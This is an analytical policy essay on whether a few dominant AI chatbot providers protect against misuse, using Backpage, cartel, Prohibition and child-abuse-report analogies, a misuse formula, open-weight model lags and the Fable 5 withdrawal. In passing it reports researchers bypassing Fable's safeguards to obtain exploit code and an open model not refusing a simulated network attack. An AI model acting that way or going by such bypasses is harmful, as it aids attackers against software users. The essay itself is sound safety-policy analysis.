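This reasoning fits AI companies fairly well. When someone plans a shooting with ChatGPT, OpenAI faces lawsuits and bad publicity, and it can change the model or close accounts. If fifty little-known websites shared ChatGPT's users, each would suffer much less from a scandal about AI in general. Buchanan's point about policing also applies, since police can learn to work with three large providers more easily than with fifty small ones.

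Buchanan's argument about output does not carry over to AI. His monopolist sells a harmful product, whereas OpenAI sells mostly useful answers, with harmful ones as a small by-product. OpenAI limits harmful answers through refusals and bans rather than high prices, and it gives its basic product away because it gains from having more users. Its interest in growth could work against safety, since each new restriction risks driving some customers away. An AI company also cannot use force to keep newcomers out, as a crime boss can, so it cannot stop others from publishing open-weight models.

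### Online sex advertising after Backpage

Backpage was an American classified-advertising website that dominated online advertising for commercial sex. Most of what follows comes from GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021).

The market had already lost one leader, Craigslist, in 2010. That September, Craigslist removed its "adult" section after 17 state attorneys general objected that people were using the site for prostitution and sex trafficking. Buyers and sellers then moved to Backpage, which became the new leader, so the closure did not fragment the market for long.

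The second closure had a different result. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, and other sites competed fiercely for its customers, but none had become dominant across the country by the time GAO reported. Five days after the seizure, a law known as FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent of promoting prostitution. Many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. GAO examined 27 sites in November 2020 to show where Backpage's customers may have gone. Nineteen mainly carried advertisements, five were boards where buyers reviewed sellers, and three arranged paid relationships.

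The new sites seem to have been worse at checking what people posted. Spam and scams increased on the advertising sites, and the head of childsafe.ai, which monitors this market, suggested that their operators might not be able to attract or afford technical staff like Backpage's. Zuckerberg similarly argued that smaller companies would spend less on policing their services. But Backpage's screening was not purely a safeguard, since prosecutors discussed its moderators many times in the criminal charges against the people who controlled the site.

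The harm to police investigations is better documented. A 2019 FBI document states that the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after authorities seized Backpage. FBI officials explained that they knew Backpage well and that it generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign operators may ignore such requests, and going through their governments can take months or years. Many of the new sites also used payment systems that made the money harder to trace.

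None of this shows that more people became victims of trafficking, because GAO counted prosecutions and websites, not victims. In the federal trafficking cases it examined, fewer defendants used Backpage after April 2018 and more used other sites, but prosecutors had been bringing fewer cases overall since 2015. It is also unclear whether fragmentation caused the FBI's difficulties, because GAO could not separate the effects of the seizure from those of FOSTA. Traffickers had also been using social media and messaging apps more since 2014, and encryption and disappearing messages on those apps would have hindered investigators even if Backpage had survived.

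Backpage answered police requests, but it also made advertising easy for traffickers, and its size helped them reach buyers. A fair comparison would subtract the crimes Backpage made possible from those it helped police solve, but GAO's evidence does not allow that calculation.

### Drug cartels and dark-net markets

Mexico is the usual example of a break-up that led to more violence. President Felipe Calderón sent the army against the drug cartels in December 2006, and over the next few years his government arrested or killed many of their leaders. Some large cartels split into rival groups. Homicides roughly tripled, from about 8,900 in 2007 to about 27,000 in 2011.

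One possible reason, based on Leeson and Rogers's theory, is that nobody was left with the authority to stop the fighting. *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa, 1997) describes how a crackdown can also backfire when the boss remains in charge. In its model, a crime boss charges small criminals a fee and attacks some of those who refuse to pay. If he knows what each one earns, he can set fees they will all accept, so he never has to attack. If he doesn't, he charges everyone the same fee, and those who earn the least refuse. Tougher policing reduces all their earnings, so more of them refuse and more may be attacked.

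However, Mexico had several competing cartels before Calderón's campaign, and some were already fighting over smuggling routes. The army's operations may have added to the killing. The government also had reason to pursue leaders where violence was already growing, so violence may have led to some of the arrests. Even if fragmentation caused much of the increase, the case is weak evidence about AI companies, which do not use violence to compete for customers.

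Dark-net markets, hidden websites where people buy drugs with cryptocurrency, are technically closer to AI products. The FBI closed Silk Road, the first large one, in October 2013, and a successor with the same name opened the next month. In July 2017 police closed AlphaBay, then the largest. Many of its users moved to a competitor called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over and were running to identify buyers and sellers. The trap would have caught far fewer people if they had scattered over dozens of small markets instead of moving to the same one.

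The closures did not end online drug sales, but that does not mean they increased harm. Counting markets cannot show whether harm rose, because some buyers may have given up, others may have gone back to street dealers, and the drugs may have been more or less dangerous in each case.

### When more sellers helped

Breaking up a harmful market did not make it worse when the United States ended Prohibition in 1933. Lawful competitors swamped the criminal liquor industry, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Crime and Economics*. The number of sellers rose, and gangs lost a large source of income.

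Whether the repeal of Prohibition counts as a success depends on the harm being considered. Competition from lawful sellers gave gangs less reason to fight over alcohol. The national homicide rate fell after 1933, although the economy was also recovering from the Depression then. But legal alcohol was easier to buy, and by Buchanan's reasoning, greater sales are the harm to expect from competition.

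Unlike the sellers they replaced, the new alcohol sellers after Prohibition operated openly, could lose their licences and had to obey inspectors. The market fragmented at the same time as the rules became stronger. An AI market with more companies, all held to the same safety standards, would resemble alcohol after Prohibition more than online sex advertising after Backpage was shut down.

### Child-protection reports and Facebook's encryption

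Reports of child sexual abuse material show what can happen when a society relies on a few companies for much of its safety work. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that American law does not require online services to search for this material, but does require them to report it once they become aware of it. The number of reports a company files therefore depends partly on how hard it searches. Online services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

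More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 filed reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies filed more than three-quarters of the reports. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, filed nearly 11 million of the year's 21.3 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

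This concentration made the total sensitive to one company's decisions. Between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger. Only the people in a conversation can read messages encrypted this way, so Meta can no longer scan them as they pass through its computers. NCMEC's chief legal officer described the consequences to Congress in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025).

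The total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but more than half of that fall was a change in counting. From March 2024, Meta could bundle many incidents, such as thousands of people sharing the same image, into one report. NCMEC calculated that the 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents:

- Apparent fall: 36.2 − 20.5 = 15.7 million
- Effect of bundling: 29.2 − 20.5 = 8.7 million
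- Fall in reported incidents: 36.2 − 29.2 = 7.0 million

After adjusting for bundling, NCMEC found that Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents than in 2023, equal to 19 percent of that year's total for all companies. NCMEC considers encryption the most probable cause. Meta also stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition, which explains at most 200,000 of the missing reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and the cloud company Synchronoss each filed at least 20 percent fewer reports. Since Facebook's decline nearly matches the overall one, increases at other companies must have roughly offset the declines at those five.

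Souras told Congress that the decline did not mean fewer crimes. She is probably right about Facebook, because offenders are unlikely to have stopped just when the company could no longer see their messages. But the figures show only that Meta saw less abuse, so they cannot establish that abuse increased. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* reports that referrals to the authorities about abuse material fell by about 24 percent between the first and second halves of 2024. They rose in 88 countries and territories and fell in 91, so encryption was evidently not the only influence.

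The number of reports has not recovered. The 2025 total of 21.3 million looks slightly higher than the previous year's, but it includes about 1.1 million from Amazon, which had scanned data from the public web before training AI models on it. Amazon's staff later reviewed these reports and found that 99.6 percent were false alarms, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Without the false alarms, the total was about 20.2 million.

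Even that smaller figure includes reports of adults approaching children online for sex. A 2024 law required companies to make these reports, and they rose from 546,000 in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2025. Other kinds of report must therefore have fallen by about a million, unless companies merely changed how they labelled them.

Fewer reports do not necessarily mean that police have lost as many useful leads. Meta told Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating how companies report, that in many countries reports can arrive faster than police can assess them. Meta has an obvious interest in playing down the missing reports, but the reports do have quality problems. More than a tenth of those the technology industry filed in 2025 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened, and TikTok, which filed 3.6 million, routinely reported material unrelated to child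 abuse.

Large companies did not reliably file more useful reports than small ones. None of the 2,838 reports from Invoke AI, an image-generation company, gave a usable location, and none of Amazon's did either. More than 90 percent of the reports from xAI, which makes Grok, were at first useless to police because they included too little information about the user.

Concentration did make the problems easier to correct, as it did with nudify apps in the app stores. In April 2026 Grassley wrote to eight companies that had filed 81 percent of the previous year's reports. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had made significant improvements. Grassley's own office published this account and credited him with the improvements, although NCMEC had already seen several of the companies improve early in the year.

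### A change in the rules

In December 2020, a change in European Union law stopped services from voluntarily scanning private messages. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent until the EU passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. No large service had closed and nobody had needed to move, so a legal change alone can cause a drop in reports that people might blame on fragmentation.

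The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, but this time the expiry made no difference to the number of tips about child abuse reaching Germany's federal police, according to Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. The police were still receiving more than 10,000 a month in late June. Some companies may have kept scanning, or more of the tips may have come from material that the exemption did not cover. These figures cover less than three months in one country, so they do not overturn the earlier result, but they are a reason not to assume that every loss of scanning will halve reports.

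### How well do these cases transfer to AI?

Several things changed at once in most of these markets, and the number of sellers was only one of them:

| Case | Change in concentration | What else changed | Direct evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage, 2018 | Many sites replaced one leader | A new law; sites moved abroad | None in GAO's report |
| Mexican cartels, 2007–2011 | Some large groups split | Army operations; existing cartel wars | Homicides roughly tripled |
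| Alcohol after 1933 | Lawful sellers displaced gangs | Licensing; economic recovery | Homicides fell |
| Facebook Messenger, 2023–24 | None | Meta could no longer read messages | None; reported incidents fell |

Only Mexico had a clear rise in a direct measure of harm, and it is the case least like AI. Backpage is a closer parallel, because its successors were websites with fewer resources and less contact with the American police. But GAO documented a loss of evidence there rather than a clear rise in harm. Facebook lost far more evidence without any break-up, and an AI company could do the same by encrypting conversations so that it couldn't monitor them.

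It matters which of these changes happens. For example, suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year on one chatbot, which blocks 80 percent of them, so 200 succeed.

- If the users spread over five equally careful chatbots, 200 attempts still succeed.
- If the whole market doubles in size with no change in its structure, 400 succeed.
- If a quarter of the attempts move to chatbots that block nothing, (750 × 20%) + 250 = 400 succeed.
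- If the original chatbot stops keeping records, 200 still succeed, but the police learn about fewer of them.

Harm doubles in both the second and third cases, but in the second this is only because the market grew. Someone who looked only at the number of successful attacks might blame fragmentation for both increases.

The third case, in which users move to sellers with weaker safeguards, is the one to worry about. Some of Backpage's customers seem to have done this, but no precedent here isolates it. ChatGPT's recent loss of market share mostly resembles the first case, because Gemini and Claude gained most of what it lost on the web. When people switch to uncensored models on their own computers, they have weaker safeguards and the records are lost too, so any extra harm they cause would be especially hard to count.

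## What is weakening the protection, and by how much?

More harmful attempts succeed when people move them from careful products to less careful ones. Better open-weight models, cheaper hardware and competition between AI companies could all lead people to do this. A simple formula combining the three premises shows how much each of these causes could matter.

### A formula for successful attempts

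Suppose that people make N harmful attempts in a year, and that every AI product is either well moderated or lightly moderated. The formula uses four shares, each between 0 and 1:

- f is the first-choice share, the share of attempts that begin on a well-moderated product.
- b is the block rate of the well-moderated products.
- c is the block rate of the lightly moderated ones.
- d is the displacement rate, the share of blocked attempts that people then make on a lightly moderated product.

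An attempt can succeed in three ways. It can begin on a well-moderated product that fails to stop it, which happens to a share f(1 − b) of all attempts. A well-moderated product can block it, after which the person tries a lightly moderated one and succeeds, which happens to a share f·b·d(1 − c). Or it can begin and succeed on a lightly moderated product, which adds (1 − f)(1 − c). Altogether:

successes = N × [f(1 − b) + f·b·d(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − c)]

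Nobody has measured these shares for real misuse, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, that careful products block 80 percent of what they receive (b = 0.8) and that the others block 20 percent (c = 0.2). Casual misusers mostly start on a careful product and rarely go further, while determined ones mostly start elsewhere and rarely give up:

| How the attempt succeeds | Casual misuse (f = 0.9, d = 0.2) | Determined misuse (f = 0.3, d = 0.9) |
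|---|---|---|
| A careful product fails to stop it | 180 | 60 |
| A careful product blocks it, and it succeeds elsewhere | 115 | 173 |
| It begins on a lightly moderated product | 80 | 560 |
| Total | 375 | 793 |

If every attempt began on a lightly moderated product, 800 would succeed. Starting on well-moderated products therefore prevents about 425 successes in the casual case and only seven in the determined one. With these numbers, market concentration gives almost no protection against determined misuse.

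The casual protection can also shrink quickly. If f fell from 0.9 to 0.5, successes would rise from 375 to about 564, and 44 percent of the protection would be lost.

The next table shows how many extra successes follow when one share gets worse by 10 percentage points and the others stay the same:

| Change | Casual misuse | Determined misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attempts begin on careful products (f) | +47 | +2 |
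| Careful products block less (b) | +76 | +8 |
| More blocked attempts move elsewhere (d) | +58 | +19 |
| Lightly moderated products block less (c) | +24 | +92 |

The careful products' block rate matters most for casual misuse. Nearly all determined attempts at misuse end up on lightly moderated products, so stopping them depends on how much those products block.

The formula assumes a fixed number of attempts, N, which is often unrealistic. During the Grok episode, requests for sexualised images rose sharply within days because of publicity and because the tool was free and easy to use. A product that makes misuse easier can therefore increase N as well as the share of attempts that succeed.

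The formula also gives a second try only to people who start on a careful product. If everyone moved after a refusal (d = 1), 84 percent of people who started on a careful product would succeed, compared with 80 percent of those who started on a lightly moderated one. This hardly matters for casual misuse, but it is one reason not to take the tiny figure of seven literally. A bigger problem is that the formula counts a cruel prank and a bombing as one success each.

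### When stricter safeguards backfire

A company that makes its chatbot stricter raises b, but it may also drive people away, which lowers f. In the casual case, one more percentage point of b prevents about 7.6 successes per 1,000 attempts, while each point of f lost adds about 4.7. Dividing the first number by the second gives the break-even point:

7.56 ÷ 4.72 ≈ 1.6

One more point of strictness therefore backfires if it drives away more than about 1.6 points of f.

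For example, suppose the careful products raise their block rate from 80 to 85 percent. If f falls from 90 to 87 percent, successes drop from 375 to about 353. If f falls to 80 percent, successes rise to about 389, so the stricter safeguards have made things worse.

The break-even point changes as products become stricter. If they already blocked 95 percent, blocking one more point would do more harm than good once f fell by about 1.3 points, because each person who left would leave behind better safeguards. For determined misuse, f would have to fall by about 3.5 points, because those people lose little protection by leaving. However, the stricter safeguards would also prevent less than one success per 1,000 determined attempts.

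Strict safeguards need not drive many people away if they stop only harmful requests, because people with innocent questions never encounter them. People who are blocked may start with another product next time, but a casual misuser may not try again. A filter that also refuses medical questions or violent fiction is riskier, because it gives innocent users a reason to find an uncensored product, which they might later use for something harmful.

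### Leakage from partly regulated industries

Economists who study pollution call a similar problem *leakage*. It occurs when a government limits pollution from some producers and their customers switch to producers the limits do not cover. Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009) simulated limits on carbon dioxide from California's electricity sector. Limits that exempted out-of-state producers achieved about a third of the reductions that limits on all producers did, at more than twice the cost per ton. Leakage may not explain the whole shortfall, because the exempt producers also had no reason to cut their existing emissions.

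Partial regulation leaves emissions higher than full regulation would if the regulated producers are cleaner than their competitors, according to Fowlie's working paper. If they are dirtier, Fowlie adds, partial regulation can lead to lower emissions than full regulation, because production shifts towards the cleaner, unregulated firms.

Restricting one AI product can send users to others with stronger or weaker safeguards. When X restricted Grok, anyone who left for ChatGPT's image generator met stronger safeguards. A rule that applied only to the most careful AI companies would push people toward weaker ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models may have this weakness. It covers the cyber risks of certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

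The formula also gives a leakage rate for chatbots. When careful products block additional attempts, a share d(1 − c) of those attempts succeeds elsewhere, which is 16 percent in the casual case and 72 percent in the determined one. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25 to 30 percent, or much higher, for steel under the European Union's emissions trading system. Leakage of 30 percent would still leave most of the benefit, so some displacement is a poor argument against having safeguards at all.

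Leakage can also vary within one industry. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, imports exceeded 20 percent of the American cement market in the years before one study of it, but inland areas typically faced little foreign competition. Substitutes are likewise easier to find for some kinds of AI misuse than for others. Someone who wants a fake nude can choose from scores of websites, but someone who wants the most capable hacking assistant may have only a few closed models to choose from.

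The comparison with carbon is imperfect because an AI request that moves to a weaker model may produce a less dangerous answer, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. How much this helps depends on how far behind the uncensored models are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from an index that combines many tests. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

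By this measure, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the comparable closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for it, and that no previous open-weight model had scored so well against the leading closed ones.

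Other groups have measured the lag in different ways. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of hacking ability run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body.

| Source | Ability tested | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
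| Raschka | General | Llama 3.1 405B, at release | 71 days |
| Raschka | General | DeepSeek-R1, at release | 130 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3, at release | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, at release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 estimate | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
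| AISI | Hacking | models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | two leading models from 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 estimate | 6–7 months |

The lag in Raschka's figures does not fall steadily. Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, had the longest lag of the five models. It was the best American open-weight model but not the best in the world, so its lag matters less to someone willing to use a Chinese model. Even without Ergo, the lag rose from 71 days to 130 before falling to 64.

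The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it. A figure from release day therefore makes open-weight models look closer than they usually are. Raschka points out that AI companies may also have better unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing models could be longer.

Over a longer period, the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. In the early days, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the peak lag at nearly ten months, in December 2024, and later lags at about two to three and a half months. The peak depends on the closed model used for comparison. The paper matches the open-weight DeepSeek V3 with Anthropic's Claude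 3 Opus, while SemiAnalysis matches it with GPT-4o, which came out only seven months before DeepSeek V3.

Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

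Open-weight models have clearly moved closer to the best models since 2024, but the evidence that they were still catching up during 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points on its index in early 2026, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap is still noticeable in difficult work, but most casual misuse needs no exceptional ability, so a model a few months behind the best is probably good enough for it.

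### Why the lag matters when few people move

The formula counts successful attempts, so it doesn't include the extra damage each one can do when an uncensored model becomes more capable. Suppose 20 determined people try to write malicious software with open-weight models, and 16 of them get usable help. If a new model lets each of the 16 do five times as much damage, the total damage rises fivefold, even though nobody has switched products and f, b, c and d are unchanged.

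The danger can grow even if the lag stays constant. If open-weight models always stay four months behind closed models, they still gain every ability that closed models gain, four months later. A shorter lag mainly reduces the time to prepare. AISI describes this time as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the lag falls from eight months to four, a hospital has half as long to find and repair weaknesses in its computers.

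In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models repeated the jump after the usual four to seven months, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether they would. Open-weight models had so far matched only closed models released before the jump.

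NIST, the American standards agency, reported an early result for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company's network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models, which are closed, reached 28.5. It did better than GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had led AISI's tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

A model can be dangerous without being the best. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That price would deter a prankster but not a criminal group. For attacks like this, what a single skilled group can do with an open-weight model matters much more than how many people use such models.

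A shorter lag can also raise the displacement rate. People who left Reddit for Voat were more likely to find a usable substitute once Voat had grown, and pornography viewers switched readily to sites that were just as good. When Llama 2 was current, a person refused by one chatbot would have found a much worse one elsewhere. Today the alternative may be nearly as good, so more people who try it may stay.

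Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points depend on the lag, because a longer lag lets defenders do more of their work before attackers have equally good tools.

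### Cheaper hardware and cheaper hosting

The leading open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the model would need 1,500 gigabytes of memory:

- Memory needed: 3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,500 gigabytes
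- Graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each: 1,500 ÷ 32 ≈ 47

Smaller models are catching up. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. A person with a good gaming computer would then be up to a year behind the frontier, and someone who can use a large open-weight model would be a few months behind. Epoch's estimate is more than a year old, and the leading models have since become much better at long tasks, which may be harder for small models to match.

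Better home computers make it easier to keep an uncensored model, which can lower f and raise d. They also lower c, because a model on someone's own computer has no host. For determined misuse, each fall of 10 percentage points in c added 92 successes, more than any other change in the table above.

The effect on casual misuse is probably small for now. Someone who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to buy a graphics card or spend an evening installing software. That could change if phones and laptops came with programs that easily ran any model, since ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of uncensored models.

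People can also avoid the hardware problem by renting. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can sell access to it, often cheaply. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

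DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 on these tasks, but on longer ones it made less progress than even an older, cheaper Claude model. Low prices matter mainly to people who want to repeat an attack thousands of times, since someone with one harmful question can already ask ChatGPT for free.

### Open-weight models inside ordinary apps

The first-choice share can fall without users changing their habits. Suppose a homework app, a shopping assistant or a game sends its users' messages to an OpenAI model, and the developer then replaces that model with a cheaper open-weight one. Most users will not know that anything has changed, but OpenAI can no longer see their messages or act on them.

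Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will handle a growing share of repetitive automated tasks, in new AI applications and in businesses' internal systems. Open-weight models have grown to about a third of OpenRouter's traffic, which fits that prediction, though most OpenRouter customers choose their models deliberately.

Much of this growth should have little effect on misuse, because a model that sorts invoices, for example, never receives questions about explosives. The risk comes from apps where the public can type anything.

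Even there, the result depends on the app's developer. An unaltered open-weight model can refuse well, as Falcon3 did in Tech Against Terrorism's tests, and the developer can add filters. If the app blocks as much as ChatGPT would have, the number of successful attempts stays the same. If it blocks only 20 percent, like the lightly moderated products, moving a tenth of all casual attempts to such apps would add about 47 successes to the original 375.

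Small developers may not have the staff to moderate much, and they may not keep the kind of records that allowed OpenAI to report the Florida man. But they are still hosts, so they can ban users and replace a faulty model. An open-weight model inside an app therefore weakens the protection less than the same model on a user's laptop.

A phone maker could make such a change much larger by building its default assistant on an open-weight model to save money. Its customers would then depend on a company with little experience in moderating a chatbot.

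### Competing by being more permissive

AI companies can also compete by refusing less. In 2025, for example, xAI gave Grok a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" setting for making images and videos. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for people who had verified their age, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

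OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic content feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)). Critics inside and outside the company feared it would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. In September, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and OpenAI had set no new launch date (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

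Competition does not always make companies more permissive. According to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI was dropping what its executives called peripheral projects to keep its lead in the AI market. xAI's permissive approach does not seem to have won it a lasting audience, since Grok's web visits fell by more than a third between March and October 2026. The scandal over Grok's images and the restrictions that followed may explain part of that fall.

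An adult mode could even strengthen the protection. Sexual or romantic fiction seems to be the most common use of uncensored chatbots, and most of it harms nobody. If ChatGPT allowed it, some people would have no reason to visit an uncensored site. If they later wanted something harmful, they would be more likely to start on ChatGPT, which would raise f, and less likely to know where to go after a refusal, which would keep d low.

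This only works if the company loosens the right rules. Allowing sexualised pictures of real people lowers the share of harmful attempts that ChatGPT blocks, as Grok showed, while allowing a love scene between two invented adults does not. In the casual case, a change that lowers b by one percentage point must raise f by at least 1.6 points to be worthwhile, but people who come for erotica may bring very few harmful attempts with them.

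An adult mode also needs reliable age checks to keep minors out. Strict checks can drive people away, as they did on pornography sites. OpenAI would have to choose between letting some teenagers through and losing some adults to sites that don't check ages.

OpenAI has become stricter with teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. This should protect the teenagers who stay. Some may look elsewhere, as Character.AI's young users did, but OpenAI is taking away much less than Character.AI did, and teenagers who use ChatGPT for schoolwork lose almost nothing.

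### A model with less knowledge of hacking

Moonshot tried to limit what people could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro after downloading it. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and later training exercises, but kept general programming skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking, AsiaOne reported.

This differs from training a model to refuse, because other people can remove a refusal and recover the ability behind it. If a model never learned a skill, someone would have to teach it that skill, which takes data, money and expertise. The safeguard therefore goes wherever the weights are copied, including to a laptop that no company can monitor. In the formula, it does not change f or d, but it reduces what a successful attempt can achieve, or makes some attempts fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

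Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. Without them, the model would have improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of that. A model that is good at programming in general can evidently work out much of what it needs for hacking, so removing the most obvious material has a limited effect.

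Filtering also hinders defenders, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, especially older systems that receive little attention. Filtering that makes a model worse at attacking software may also make it worse at inspecting it.

Moonshot can achieve only a limited amount alone. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is also an open model and solved more of the tasks than Kimi did, so a criminal who knows both results can choose DeepSeek instead. The cuts would do much more if every leading developer of open-weight models made them, since determined attackers would then have to retrain a model or settle for an older one.

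## Should safety policy rely on a few dominant products?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run the three chatbots that received 93 percent of visits to the seven large assistants in October 2026. A government that wants safer chatbots can make a lot of progress by dealing with these three companies. It can inspect three companies more thoroughly than three hundred, and a new rule takes effect for most users as soon as the companies change their software. With open-weight models, each developer has to act separately. Moonshot removed some hacking knowledge from its model, but this achieved little while DeepSeek offered a free model that was better at hacking.

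Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends open-weight models but agrees that the firms providing access to a model are often best placed to act against misuse. This is a reason to have companies that provide access, but those companies can be small. If a few companies serve most people, orders to those few can also change what most people use, including by withdrawing a model.

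### Two models withdrawn in one day

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

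Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. No government could have kept an open-weight model out of use until it was fixed.

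It is much less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them wrote the same demonstration. If that result is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used another model for this task. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others could check. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

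### Who controls the switch

The order was the first to extend American export controls to AI models and to providing access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department issued it in a private letter to one company, Anthropic. The department often sends such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and notes that the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

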